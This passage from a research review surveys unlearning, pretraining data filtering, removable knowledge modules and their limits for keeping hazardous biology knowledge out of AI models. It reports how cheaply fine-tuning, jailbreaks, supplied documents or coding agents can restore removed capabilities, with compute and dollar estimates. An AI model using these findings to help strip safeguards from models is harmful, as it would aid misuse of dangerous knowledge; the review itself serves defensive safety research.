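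This protection also has limits. Che and colleagues' prompt-based attacks each used a single message. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which people used hand-written jailbreaks to recover hazardous information from an RMU model that had resisted many automated ones. They accept that making knowledge hard enough to reach could be sufficient for safety, but they worry that developers can't try every jailbreak and so tend to overestimate how hard the knowledge is to reach. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models also has to reapply unlearning after each customer's training, or the customer may restore the knowledge without access to the weights.

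The case for unlearning is weak for open-weight models. Someone who downloads an unlearned model and only types questions into it will get less hazardous information than the original would have given, which may be enough to stop a casual user. But Li and colleagues state that RMU does not address the risk of relearning in open models, and running 16 training steps is easy for anyone who knows how to fine-tune. One person can restore the knowledge and publish the result, and after that other users only need to download it, as already happens with models whose refusals someone has removed.

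## Keeping hazardous knowledge out during pretraining

Refusal training and unlearning both start with a model that has already learned the hazardous material. Pretraining data filtering deletes that material before training begins. A filtered model is close to the reference that Yoon and colleagues propose for judging unlearning, a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. If the filter catches everything, the model has no hidden knowledge that a jailbreak or a little fine-tuning could bring out, so an attacker has to teach it the subject from the beginning. In practice, filters miss some documents, and teaching the subject can take little effort.

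### A filter in two stages

The most detailed public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They wanted a model that knew as little as possible about the biology WMDP covers but was otherwise normal.

The first stage of their filter is a blocklist. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on the unwanted subjects, and the researchers kept 6,178 terms that appear much more often in those papers than in general biology. A text search checks every training document for these terms, and about 92% of documents pass because they contain too few of them. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents checks the remaining documents and removes those it rates as probably hazardous. The pipeline added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

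O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The final phase, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used more high-quality and specialised text. The "strong" filter deleted every document the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it kept documents the classifier judged harmless, so it deleted only 4.96% of documents in that phase.

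| Training data | WMDP biology, stricter multiple-choice set | WMDP biology, options never shown together | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing when they could not compare the answer options. On the multiple-choice set they stayed 9 or 10 points above chance, so they had either learned some of the biology elsewhere or become good at taking tests. General scores hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from a single reading test and is no reason to think that filtering improves a model.

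The unfiltered model had less hazardous knowledge than a current model. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it answered about 50% of the original WMDP biology questions correctly, whereas gpt-oss-120b answers 86% correctly. They also did not train the models to hold a conversation.

The main result is that the filtered models resisted tampering more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the models on biothreat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. By comparison, most of the unlearned models that Che and colleagues tested regained their knowledge within 16 steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology, but it quickly disabled Circuit Breaking, a post-training method that scrambles activations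 on harmful text.

Filtering doesn't work this well for every kind of unwanted behaviour. Other researchers found that filtering toxic text out of training data sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so deleting those documents removes the facts. But a model doesn't need specialised knowledge to produce an insult or try to comply with a harmful request.

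### Anthropic's CBRN filter

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered all CBRN weapons. The researchers used a classifier to score every pretraining document for harmfulness and deleted those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples.

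At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% relative reduction, because they count only accuracy above guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The unfiltered model had little measurable hazardous knowledge, and the filter removed a third of it. Scores on general knowledge, computer code and prose did not drop significantly. The result is encouraging because it comes from a leading developer's own pretraining, but the unfiltered model was already so close to guessing that the result is weak evidence about highly capable models. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning restores the lost accuracy, and they leave that question for future work.

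Chen and colleagues' attempts to build the classifier also show how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate classifier on a test set of artificial documents. Running it on the whole training set was too expensive, so the researchers tried it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. Models trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers think real training documents may differ too much from the artificial ones.

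### Filtering single tokens

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard useful text along with a few hazardous paragraphs or leave those paragraphs in. To avoid this, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show much dangerous knowledge, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in. They aimed to train a model that knows no medicine but still knows biology, the most closely related subject they wanted to keep.

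To label tokens, Rathi and Radford used patterns that other researchers had isolated in the activations of Gemma 2 9B, and had Claude pick out the 600 or so that relate to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these patterns, or if it activated one and stood next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule catches phrases such as "insert the catheter", where only one word is medical on its own. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the full training set.

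They tried two ways of handling the medical tokens. With loss masking, the model reads the tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces the tokens, so the model doesn't see them.

Removing the tokens worked better. The researchers measured how badly models predicted the next token in medical papers. At 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model would need only about one seven-thousandth of the training compute to predict medical text as well as the model with medical tokens removed, and about one thirtieth to match the model trained with document filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but didn't affect other subjects. The effect on medicine grew with model size.

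A model trained on filtered data may not know enough about a subject to recognise questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with medical tokens removed from its pretraining data refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. It could not reliably distinguish between medical specialties, so developers could not use this method to allow some medical topics and block others.

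### Training against a subject

Filtering withholds information but gives the model no signal about the unwanted subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried to go further by adding documents with deliberately false biology to the training data. This had no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the documents still made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

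Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use the deleted documents themselves as examples of what not to learn. Like Rathi and Radford, they take medicine as the stand-in subject. They first delete the most medical documents, up to 20% of all tokens, and train on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they insert one step that makes the model worse at predicting a batch of the deleted text, drawn from the most medical 5%. The inserted step is

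θ(new) = Update(θ, ∇L(θ); c × η)

with L(θ) = −ℓ(θ)

- θ stands for the model's weights.
- ℓ(θ) is the ordinary text-prediction loss on the deleted medical documents. The minus sign reverses the goal, so making L small means making the medical loss large.
- ∇L(θ) is the gradient, which gives the direction in which a change of weights raises L fastest.
- Update is one step of the training algorithm, which moves the weights so as to lower L.
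- η is the current step size in ordinary training, and c sets how much larger the inserted steps are. Glarou and Jaggi used c = 5 for most models and c = 3 for the largest.

With the simplest training algorithm, the rule becomes θ(new) = θ + cη∇ℓ(θ), with a plus sign where ordinary training has a minus sign. This is the same gradient ascent that often ruins a finished model when developers use it for unlearning. During pretraining, the 50 ordinary steps between inserted steps keep restoring what the model is supposed to know.

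Modern training algorithms also keep running averages of past gradients, and DETER keeps one set for ordinary steps and another for inserted steps. When a model with 113 million weights used one set for both, its loss on biology papers was 25.6 higher than an unfiltered model's, compared with 0.57 higher with separate sets. Sharing one set did not make the model harder to retrain.

To measure tamper resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, and counted the tokens it took to match an unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers. These are the results for models with about 1 billion weights:

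| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed | Compared with filtering | Rise in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0× | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× | 1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4× | 0.59 |

DETER required about 20 times as much retraining as filtering alone and about 14 times as much as filtering followed by RMU. It also damaged biology knowledge less than RMU or token filtering did. In the smallest model, DETER required only three times as much retraining as filtering, so the method appears to improve with model size. However, the results across sizes are not fully comparable, because the researchers used a weaker setting of DETER and a heavier token filter for the largest model.

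However, retraining undid every method within the limit the researchers set, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the model's pretraining data. When Glarou and Jaggi continued retraining well past the point where the models matched the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed, DETER still did better than document filtering on medical exam questions, but no longer better than token filtering.

DETER aims for more than removal, because it tries to make a model harder to teach than one that has never met the subject.

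### Modules that developers can remove

Filtering produces a model with one fixed set of knowledge. A company that wants to offer virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory but withhold it from the public would have to train two models, which is prohibitively expensive at the largest sizes. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason. It presents an alternative called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

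GRAM, as Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, explain it, adds small groups of neurons to every layer of the network, with one group, or module, for each sensitive subject. The output of the enlarged part of a layer is

h(out) = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

where h is the input, E₁ is the large shared core and E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules. Each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off.

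During training, a label on each batch of text determines which weights learn from it. Ordinary text trains the core. For a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module predict the text together. The module always learns from the batch, while the core learns from it only with a set probability, 0.5 in the main experiment. During some ordinary batches, a random module is also on so that the core learns to work with or without it. Virology knowledge therefore collects mainly in the virology module, and switching off or deleting the module removes the knowledge.

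The main experiment used an 800-million-weight model and covered four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each subject had a module that could be switched on or off, so one training run gave 2⁴ = 16 configurations. Roland and colleagues averaged their main results over the five configurations with no module or just one on. In a separate test with all four on, the model kept its performance in every subject.

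They report results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts a type of text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In an early trial on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, and separately filtered models scored 0.96. On one topic that both were meant to lose, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered model scored 0.65. GRAM's results on the four real subjects were also close to those of filtering, and it used a fifth of the training compute that five separate models would need.

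Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the gap between kept and removed subjects widened as models grew. They trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes. The 5-billion-weight GRAM model scored unexpectedly high on the subject it kept, which they attribute to its settings.

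GRAM's effect depends on what the developer does with the module. Deleting it before publishing the weights removes the knowledge it held. If a company instead keeps the module on its servers and switches it off for most users, the company still has the capability, but those users cannot reach it with a jailbreak because the module takes no part in computing their answers. Either way, the core may have learned some of the subject during the batches when it was not frozen.

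#### Knowledge localization and removable experts

GRAM builds on *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method called Selective Gradient Masking. This method reserves a small part of the existing network for the unwanted subject instead of adding modules. Text labelled as being about that subject can change only the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. The researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed biology. The model was as hard to retrain in biology as one trained with strict filtering, which also deleted all articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Unlike the strictly filtered model, it kept some knowledge of those subjects. The method made general learning about 5% less efficient.

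Both methods require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. Each layer of such a model has many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from those the router picks unusually often for hazardous text. During further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts, and general text changes only the old ones. The developer then removes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to what remains.

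On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model far larger than any in the pretraining studies, REX lowered the WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%. Jin and colleagues report that removing the experts lowered the score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, by less than 3 points. The full process lowered the MMLU score by 5.2 points compared with the original model.

It is less clear how much of the hazardous knowledge REX moves. Intern-S2, another of the three models tested, scored 83.4% on biology at the start and still scored 64.3% after the researchers cut out the experts. The RMU step lowered the score to 29.6%. Most of the fall on that model therefore came from RMU, which other researchers have repeatedly found to hide knowledge.

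Jin and colleagues also tested durability differently from the other studies. They fine-tuned the REX model with its removable experts in place, so that those experts could absorb hazardous knowledge, and cut them out afterwards. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the Qwen model treated with RMU rose from 44.1% back to 78.3%, while the REX version rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. This is useful to a developer who wants to keep training a model before release, but the test doesn't show what someone could restore after downloading the finished model, which no longer has the experts.

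### Comparing the durability claims

Published figures for how much fine-tuning it takes to undo these methods differ enormously, even for the same method.

| Study and method | Model size (weights) | What counts as recovery | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues: document filtering | 6.9 billion | Accuracy on WMDP biology | Resisted up to about 300 million | 0.06% |
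| Shilov and colleagues: strict filtering | 254 million | Loss on Wikipedia biology | 92 million | 2.5% |
| Shilov and colleagues: Selective Gradient Masking | 254 million | Loss on Wikipedia biology | 92 million | 2.5% |
| Shilov and colleagues: RMU | 254 million | Loss on Wikipedia biology | 13 million | 0.35% |
| Glarou and Jaggi: document filtering | 1 billion | Loss on PubMed papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
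| Glarou and Jaggi: DETER | 1 billion | Loss on PubMed papers | 2.09 million | 0.010% |

The effect of document filtering lasts for about 300 million tokens of further training in one study and 100,000 in another, a 3,000-fold difference. Much of this difference probably comes from how the researchers measured the recovery of the filtered knowledge.

Text-prediction loss is an average over every token, and most tokens in a medical paper are not medical facts. A model can therefore lower its loss quickly by learning the phrasing, layout and common vocabulary of these papers. A sample of 100,000 tokens is roughly 75,000 words, too few to cover much of medicine. To answer a WMDP question, a model needs a particular fact, which it may not encounter until it has trained on a great many papers.

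How quickly a filtered model catches up also depends on the unfiltered model it is compared with. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model was trained on medical text from educational web pages, while the fine-tuning and the test both used journal papers. A filtered model can catch up quickly in that setting because the unfiltered model hadn't specialised in journal papers either. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model was trained on about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia's biology articles, and the test used more articles of the same kind. The filtered model had to be trained on about two thirds as much biology text to match it.

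The studies also stop at different points. Glarou and Jaggi record when a model matches the unfiltered one. The 300 million figure from O'Brien and colleagues is the length of their longest test.

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, and they consistently favour intervening before or during pretraining, though the size of the advantage varies. In Shilov and colleagues' test, strict filtering lasted seven times as long as RMU. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, token removal lasted 13 times as long as RMU, but document filtering lasted only 1.5 times as long.

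#### What it costs to undo a filter

The 10,000 steps of fine-tuning that the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard resisted cost little to run. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had reported about 17 hours of computing on two specialised chips. Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for four fine-tuning runs, which makes one run about 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. If the 17 hours were for a single run, it would cost about $170, which is still a small sum for anyone serious about reversing the safeguard.

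By the same yardstick, DETER's 2.09 million tokens cost almost nothing. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so:

- the *Deep Ignorance* test needed about 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations;
- undoing DETER needed about 6 × 1.03 billion × 2.09 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations.

The second figure is a thousandth of the first, so the cost is around five cents. DETER has the largest advantage over filtering in any of these studies, but its absolute cost to an attacker is among the smallest.

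O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle. Building the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and truly hazardous material should be harder to assemble than a deliberately mild substitute. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the estimate of less than $100 assumes the attacker already has suitable data. Some attackers would also lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. Nobody has measured how much the data would cost or how good it would have to be, so the full cost of undoing a filter is unknown.

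A filtered model that recovers hazardous knowledge after training on thousands of papers has probably learned the subject from them, unlike a model that recovers from unlearning after a few training steps. Filtering can therefore count as removal even if retraining takes little compute, but its protection is limited because a model that already handles language well can learn a new subject quickly.

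It is also uncertain whether larger models will be harder to retrain. Roland and colleagues found that retraining on 0.5 million tokens restored less knowledge in larger models, for both GRAM and filtering. But they gave larger models more pretraining without increasing the number of retraining tokens, so the attack was smaller relative to pretraining. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, as models grew ninefold.

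### Labelling errors and the cost to useful knowledge

Every method here depends on labels that mark which text is hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted documents in a test set that included ordinary web text, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. The list included "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", which also appear in much harmless medical writing. The researchers chose to delete too much because a missed document can teach a model what the filter was meant to keep out.

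Modules work better than filtering when labels are missing. When Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.85 for filtering and 0.60 for GRAM, where lower is better. Their explanation is that once a module has begun to specialise in virology, unlabelled virology papers also change mainly that module. Shilov and colleagues saw the same effect when they tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. The training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but afterwards the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million.

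Better labels cannot fully solve the problem of dual-use knowledge. Filtering, like unlearning, mainly hurts performance on neighbouring subjects. Chen and colleagues found that over-aggressive CBRN filtering mostly hurt ordinary chemistry and biology, although they saw no significant loss at their chosen threshold. In Jin and colleagues' tests of biology removal, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the lost MMLU score, although they make up only 15% of the benchmark.

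Developers have published little about this drawback in their commercial models. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading companies had said by 2025 that they filter hazardous content from pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. Anthropic warns that some dual-use capabilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM could separate them cleanly.

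The evidence also comes from models much smaller than those that cause the most concern. The largest language model of disclosed size that these public studies trained from scratch on filtered data has 6.9 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The tests use medicine, Wikipedia biology or multiple-choice questions in place of weapons expertise. Roland and colleagues measured only how well models predict text, and don't know whether the later training that turns a base model into an assistant would weaken the separation between modules. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models and says it is not sure it ever will.

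## How removed knowledge can return through new data, search or reasoning

Filtering training data can keep hazardous knowledge out of a model's weights, but the same knowledge usually remains in scientific papers and public databases. A model that never learned a subject can therefore gain the capability later if someone trains it on the missing material, puts the material in its prompt, or lets it search for the material. The model may also work out an answer from harmless things it already knows. Only further training changes the weights, so people without access to the weights can still use the other methods.

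### Further training on public data

The clearest measurements of what further training requires come from biological models. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in protein sequences, which are written as strings of letters. Developers usually publish these models' weights, and much of the data that filters exclude is already public.

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other organisations, reported an experiment with ESM-2, a widely used protein model design. They trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They defined six nested tiers of proteins to exclude. The broadest tier covered all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, and narrower ones covered only human-infecting viruses or only influenza A. They compared unfiltered models with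 models of the same size trained without the proteins in one of the four broadest tiers. At the largest size, they tested only the two broadest tiers.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but hardly changed their predictions for other proteins. In a second test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. The score was the correlation between their ranking and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. Filtering lowered the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124 at 3 billion weights, but made no significant difference on this test below 650 million weights.

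Filtering had more effect on larger models because they would otherwise have learned more about viral proteins. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered model's rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, both rose by about 0.23.

These averages hide large differences between viruses. Among families with enough test sequences to compare, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the largest filtered model's decline in sequence prediction. They were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the model had become worse at ranking mutations. A filter can therefore look effective on viral proteins as a whole but do little to weaken the model's predictions for a particular virus.

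The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the excluded sequences until they predicted viral proteins as well as the unfiltered models did. The table shows how much computing this took for the slowest group to recover, mostly viruses that infect bacteria and unclassified viruses. Maiwald and colleagues give the dollar range for the largest model, and the other costs are based on the same price per operation.

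| Model size (weights) | Computing needed (quintillions of operations) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than 0.04 | Less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Recovering the removed knowledge takes more computing in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could plausibly become a substantial obstacle at much larger sizes. However, part of the increase comes from larger models using more computing per token, not from the filter. The largest model uses 4.1 times as much computing per token as the 650-million-weight model, and recovery took between three and six times as much computing, so it may have needed little or no extra data. The increase from 150 million to 650 million weights was steeper, and the 650-million-weight model clearly needed more data than the smaller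 one. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so the trend is uncertain.

Even at the largest size, recovery took less than half a percent of the computing used in pretraining. It slightly worsened the model's predictions for other proteins. The computing estimate leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. The UK AI Security Institute describes the filter as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

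#### Earlier results on Evo 2

Two studies from 2025 reached similar conclusions about Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers had excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests that measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 on some viruses and tested it on others. After less than one hour of fine-tuning on a single specialised chip, the model predicted viruses from the same genus (a group of closely related species) as the training viruses about as well as it predicted harmless DNA.

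Training helped the model much less with more distant viruses. In one family, longer training improved predictions for an unseen genus by about 20%, but they remained worse than the model's predictions for harmless DNA. In another family, it did not significantly improve predictions. Someone trying to restore the capability would therefore need data on fairly close relatives of a virus, though not necessarily on the virus itself.

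Fine-tuning Evo 2 for about 29 chip-hours also raised its correlation on mutation effects from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an unfiltered protein model. But Wei and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.159, without fine-tuning, by training a linear probe on the model's activations. They conclude that the filtered model already held some of the relevant knowledge.

That conclusion calls for caution because the probe itself learned from several thousand labelled viral mutations. When the researchers ran the same test on a Llama text model that was not trained on DNA sequences, Evo 2 scored only about 53% higher. That gap is still evidence that a model can learn something about viruses from other organisms' DNA.

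Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the same version of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of human-infecting viruses. They then tested whether it could identify mutations that help a virus escape antibodies, using a virus absent from both the original and the new training data. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random escape mutation above a random other mutation, so guessing gives 0.5. The fine-tuned model scored 0.59, and a specialised tool scored about 0.8.

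Black and colleagues also fine-tuned a control model on viruses that infect bacteria. The model trained on harmful viruses predicted 12 unseen genomes of human-infecting viruses slightly better than the control did, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the recovery was partial at best.

None of these results shows that Evo 2 is a practical danger. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a plain-language account of BioRiskEval by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, puts the correlation for the model's predictions of mutation effects at around 0.2 and calls this "far too low for reliable malicious use". The researchers who tested Evo 2 had no unfiltered copy of the model, so they could not measure how much the filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues trained both filtered and unfiltered models, so their study is better evidence about what filtering removes and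 what it takes to restore it.

#### Less expertise needed

Fine-tuning the model takes expertise as well as money and chip-hours. AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, are reducing the expertise needed. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes a test in March 2026 in which Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's Claude Code to repeat Black and colleagues' work on Evo 2. The test took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused.

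Predictions improved on the viruses used for training, but the improvement on unseen viruses was again not statistically significant. Lukosiute also had two advantages over Black and colleagues: experience in AI, and published fine-tuning code that did not exist when they did their original work. Righetti and colleagues consider the risk from the resulting model low, because other public models already do better on some tasks relevant to misuse.

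They think data may be a stronger barrier than skill or computing power. By their estimate, AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The public database of protein structures it learned from cost around $12 billion and took decades to build. Cheap fine-tuning does not give people a dangerous capability that depends on unpublished data. For this reason, both Righetti et al. and Maiwald et al. see controls on sensitive datasets as a promising safeguard.

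### Information supplied in the prompt or found by search

A language model can use information it never learned in training. If a user pastes a scientific paper into the prompt, the model can answer questions about it without any change to its weights. A model with a search tool can find such papers itself.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the excluded subjects. The model being tested saw only the question in the "closed-book" test, and also saw the abstract containing the answer in the "open-book" test.

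When given the abstract, the filtered models performed well, much like the unfiltered model. Filtering had left them without knowledge of the subject but still able to understand text about it. This is to be expected if the filter spares general ability, since a model that can follow an unfamiliar text on vaccines can usually follow one on pathogens too.

The questions were deliberately easy to answer from the abstract, even without training in biology. The result shows that a filtered model can find a fact in a short passage, but not that it could combine many papers into a working plan or notice when a paper had left out an important detail. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a model with search may give an attacker limited extra help, because anyone who can reach the same documents can read them directly. This argument is strongest for facts stated plainly in one place, and weaker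 where the difficulty lies in understanding and connecting many technical sources.

Circuit Breaking, a post-training method, did better than filtering on the open-book test. Models treated with it often failed questions even though the answer was in the prompt. A safeguard in the weights can therefore interfere with a model's use of supplied information, but it does so by suppressing a response to the subject. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with the open-book test.

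A filtered model's ability to use information it is given can also be helpful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could host a filtered model on its own servers and offer it to the public, but connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. This resembles the removable modules in GRAM, except that the sensitive knowledge would be stored in documents instead of weights.

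Nobody has yet tested whether filtered protein models can regain removed knowledge by looking up related sequences while they run. Maiwald and colleagues used an ESM-2 design, which does not do this. Some other protein models do, and the researchers expect that filtering may be less effective for them.

### Coding agents that rebuild a tool

An AI agent can also build a separate tool with a capability that the agent itself lacks. In a second study from October 2026, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio tested whether coding agents can recreate published biological AI tools from a description. This matters because some developers withhold a tool's code and weights to control who uses it.

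The agents ran on four models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. Each agent got the training data, the tool's published abstract or full paper, and 12 hours on one specialised chip, but no internet access. The researchers scored the new tool on one main measure, as a percentage of the original's score.

| Original tool | Function tested | Best score with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
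|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed closed-source tool | Proposing valid drug-like molecules | 101% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | Choosing a protein sequence to fit a given shape | 112.5% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Generating new protein shapes | No clear reproduction | $31.24 |

All four agents roughly matched the closed-source tool. On ProteinMPNN, only Claude Opus 5 beat the original, and the best attempts by the others scored between 82% and 98%. A score above 100% does not mean the agent built a better tool, because the agents knew which measure counted and optimised for it. The tests also covered only selected functions. For example, a molecule can be chemically valid but have no useful biological effect.

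RFdiffusion3 was the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% on it, but its program returned known protein structures instead of generating new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% in its best attempt with the full paper, but the shapes it produced lacked a common feature of natural proteins. The computing limit may explain some of the failure, because the original training code scored 0% when the researchers ran it for the same 12 hours.

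Withholding details made little difference. Giving the models the full paper instead of the abstract raised the average score on ProteinMPNN from 84.5% to 92.2%, but had no clear benefit for the other tools. One reason may be that the published code was in the models' training data. An automated check found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts on ProteinMPNN, but in only 3 of 24 on the closed-source tool.

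Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding a tool's code does not by itself ensure control over its capabilities. The main qualification is that the agents were given training data. An agent that had to find or create its own would face the barrier that Righetti and colleagues describe, and the experiment did not measure how hard that barrier is to overcome. Three tools are also too few to show the limits of the agents' ability.

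### Reasoning from harmless knowledge

The remaining route requires no hazardous documents, because a model could assemble forbidden knowledge from permitted parts. *UnUnlearning*, a 2024 Google DeepMind paper by Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, makes this argument most clearly.

"UnUnlearning" divides knowledge into "axioms", the basic facts, and "theorems", which combine them. In its example, an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big, striped cat is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still knows what a cat is, and it must keep "big" and "striped" because it needs them for zebras. A user who describes a big, striped cat has therefore given the model everything it needs to reason about tigers again.

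In their notation, M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning, and X̂ is the forbidden material. They argue that a suitable prompt can bring about

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

which means that the unlearned model, with the added context, responds to the forbidden material about as the original would. The argument applies equally to a model that never saw the material, so it does not depend on any flaw in the unlearning method. Removing the axioms as well would block the reasoning, but at the cost of everything else that uses them. For hazardous subjects, that could mean much of ordinary chemistry or biology.

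*UnUnlearning* offers an argument with illustrations but no experiments. Its example also relies on a user who can describe the missing concept. A novice who doesn't know what is missing couldn't do that, so the model would have to find the right combination by itself, which is much harder.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a stricter standard for removal. A model has "deeply" unlearned a fact only if a given set of rules cannot be used to deduce it from the facts the model still knows. If a model forgets who someone's grandmother is but still knows the person's mother and the mother's mother, the unlearning is superficial. This standard works for family relationships because a researcher can write down all the rules, but nobody has a comparable list for virology.

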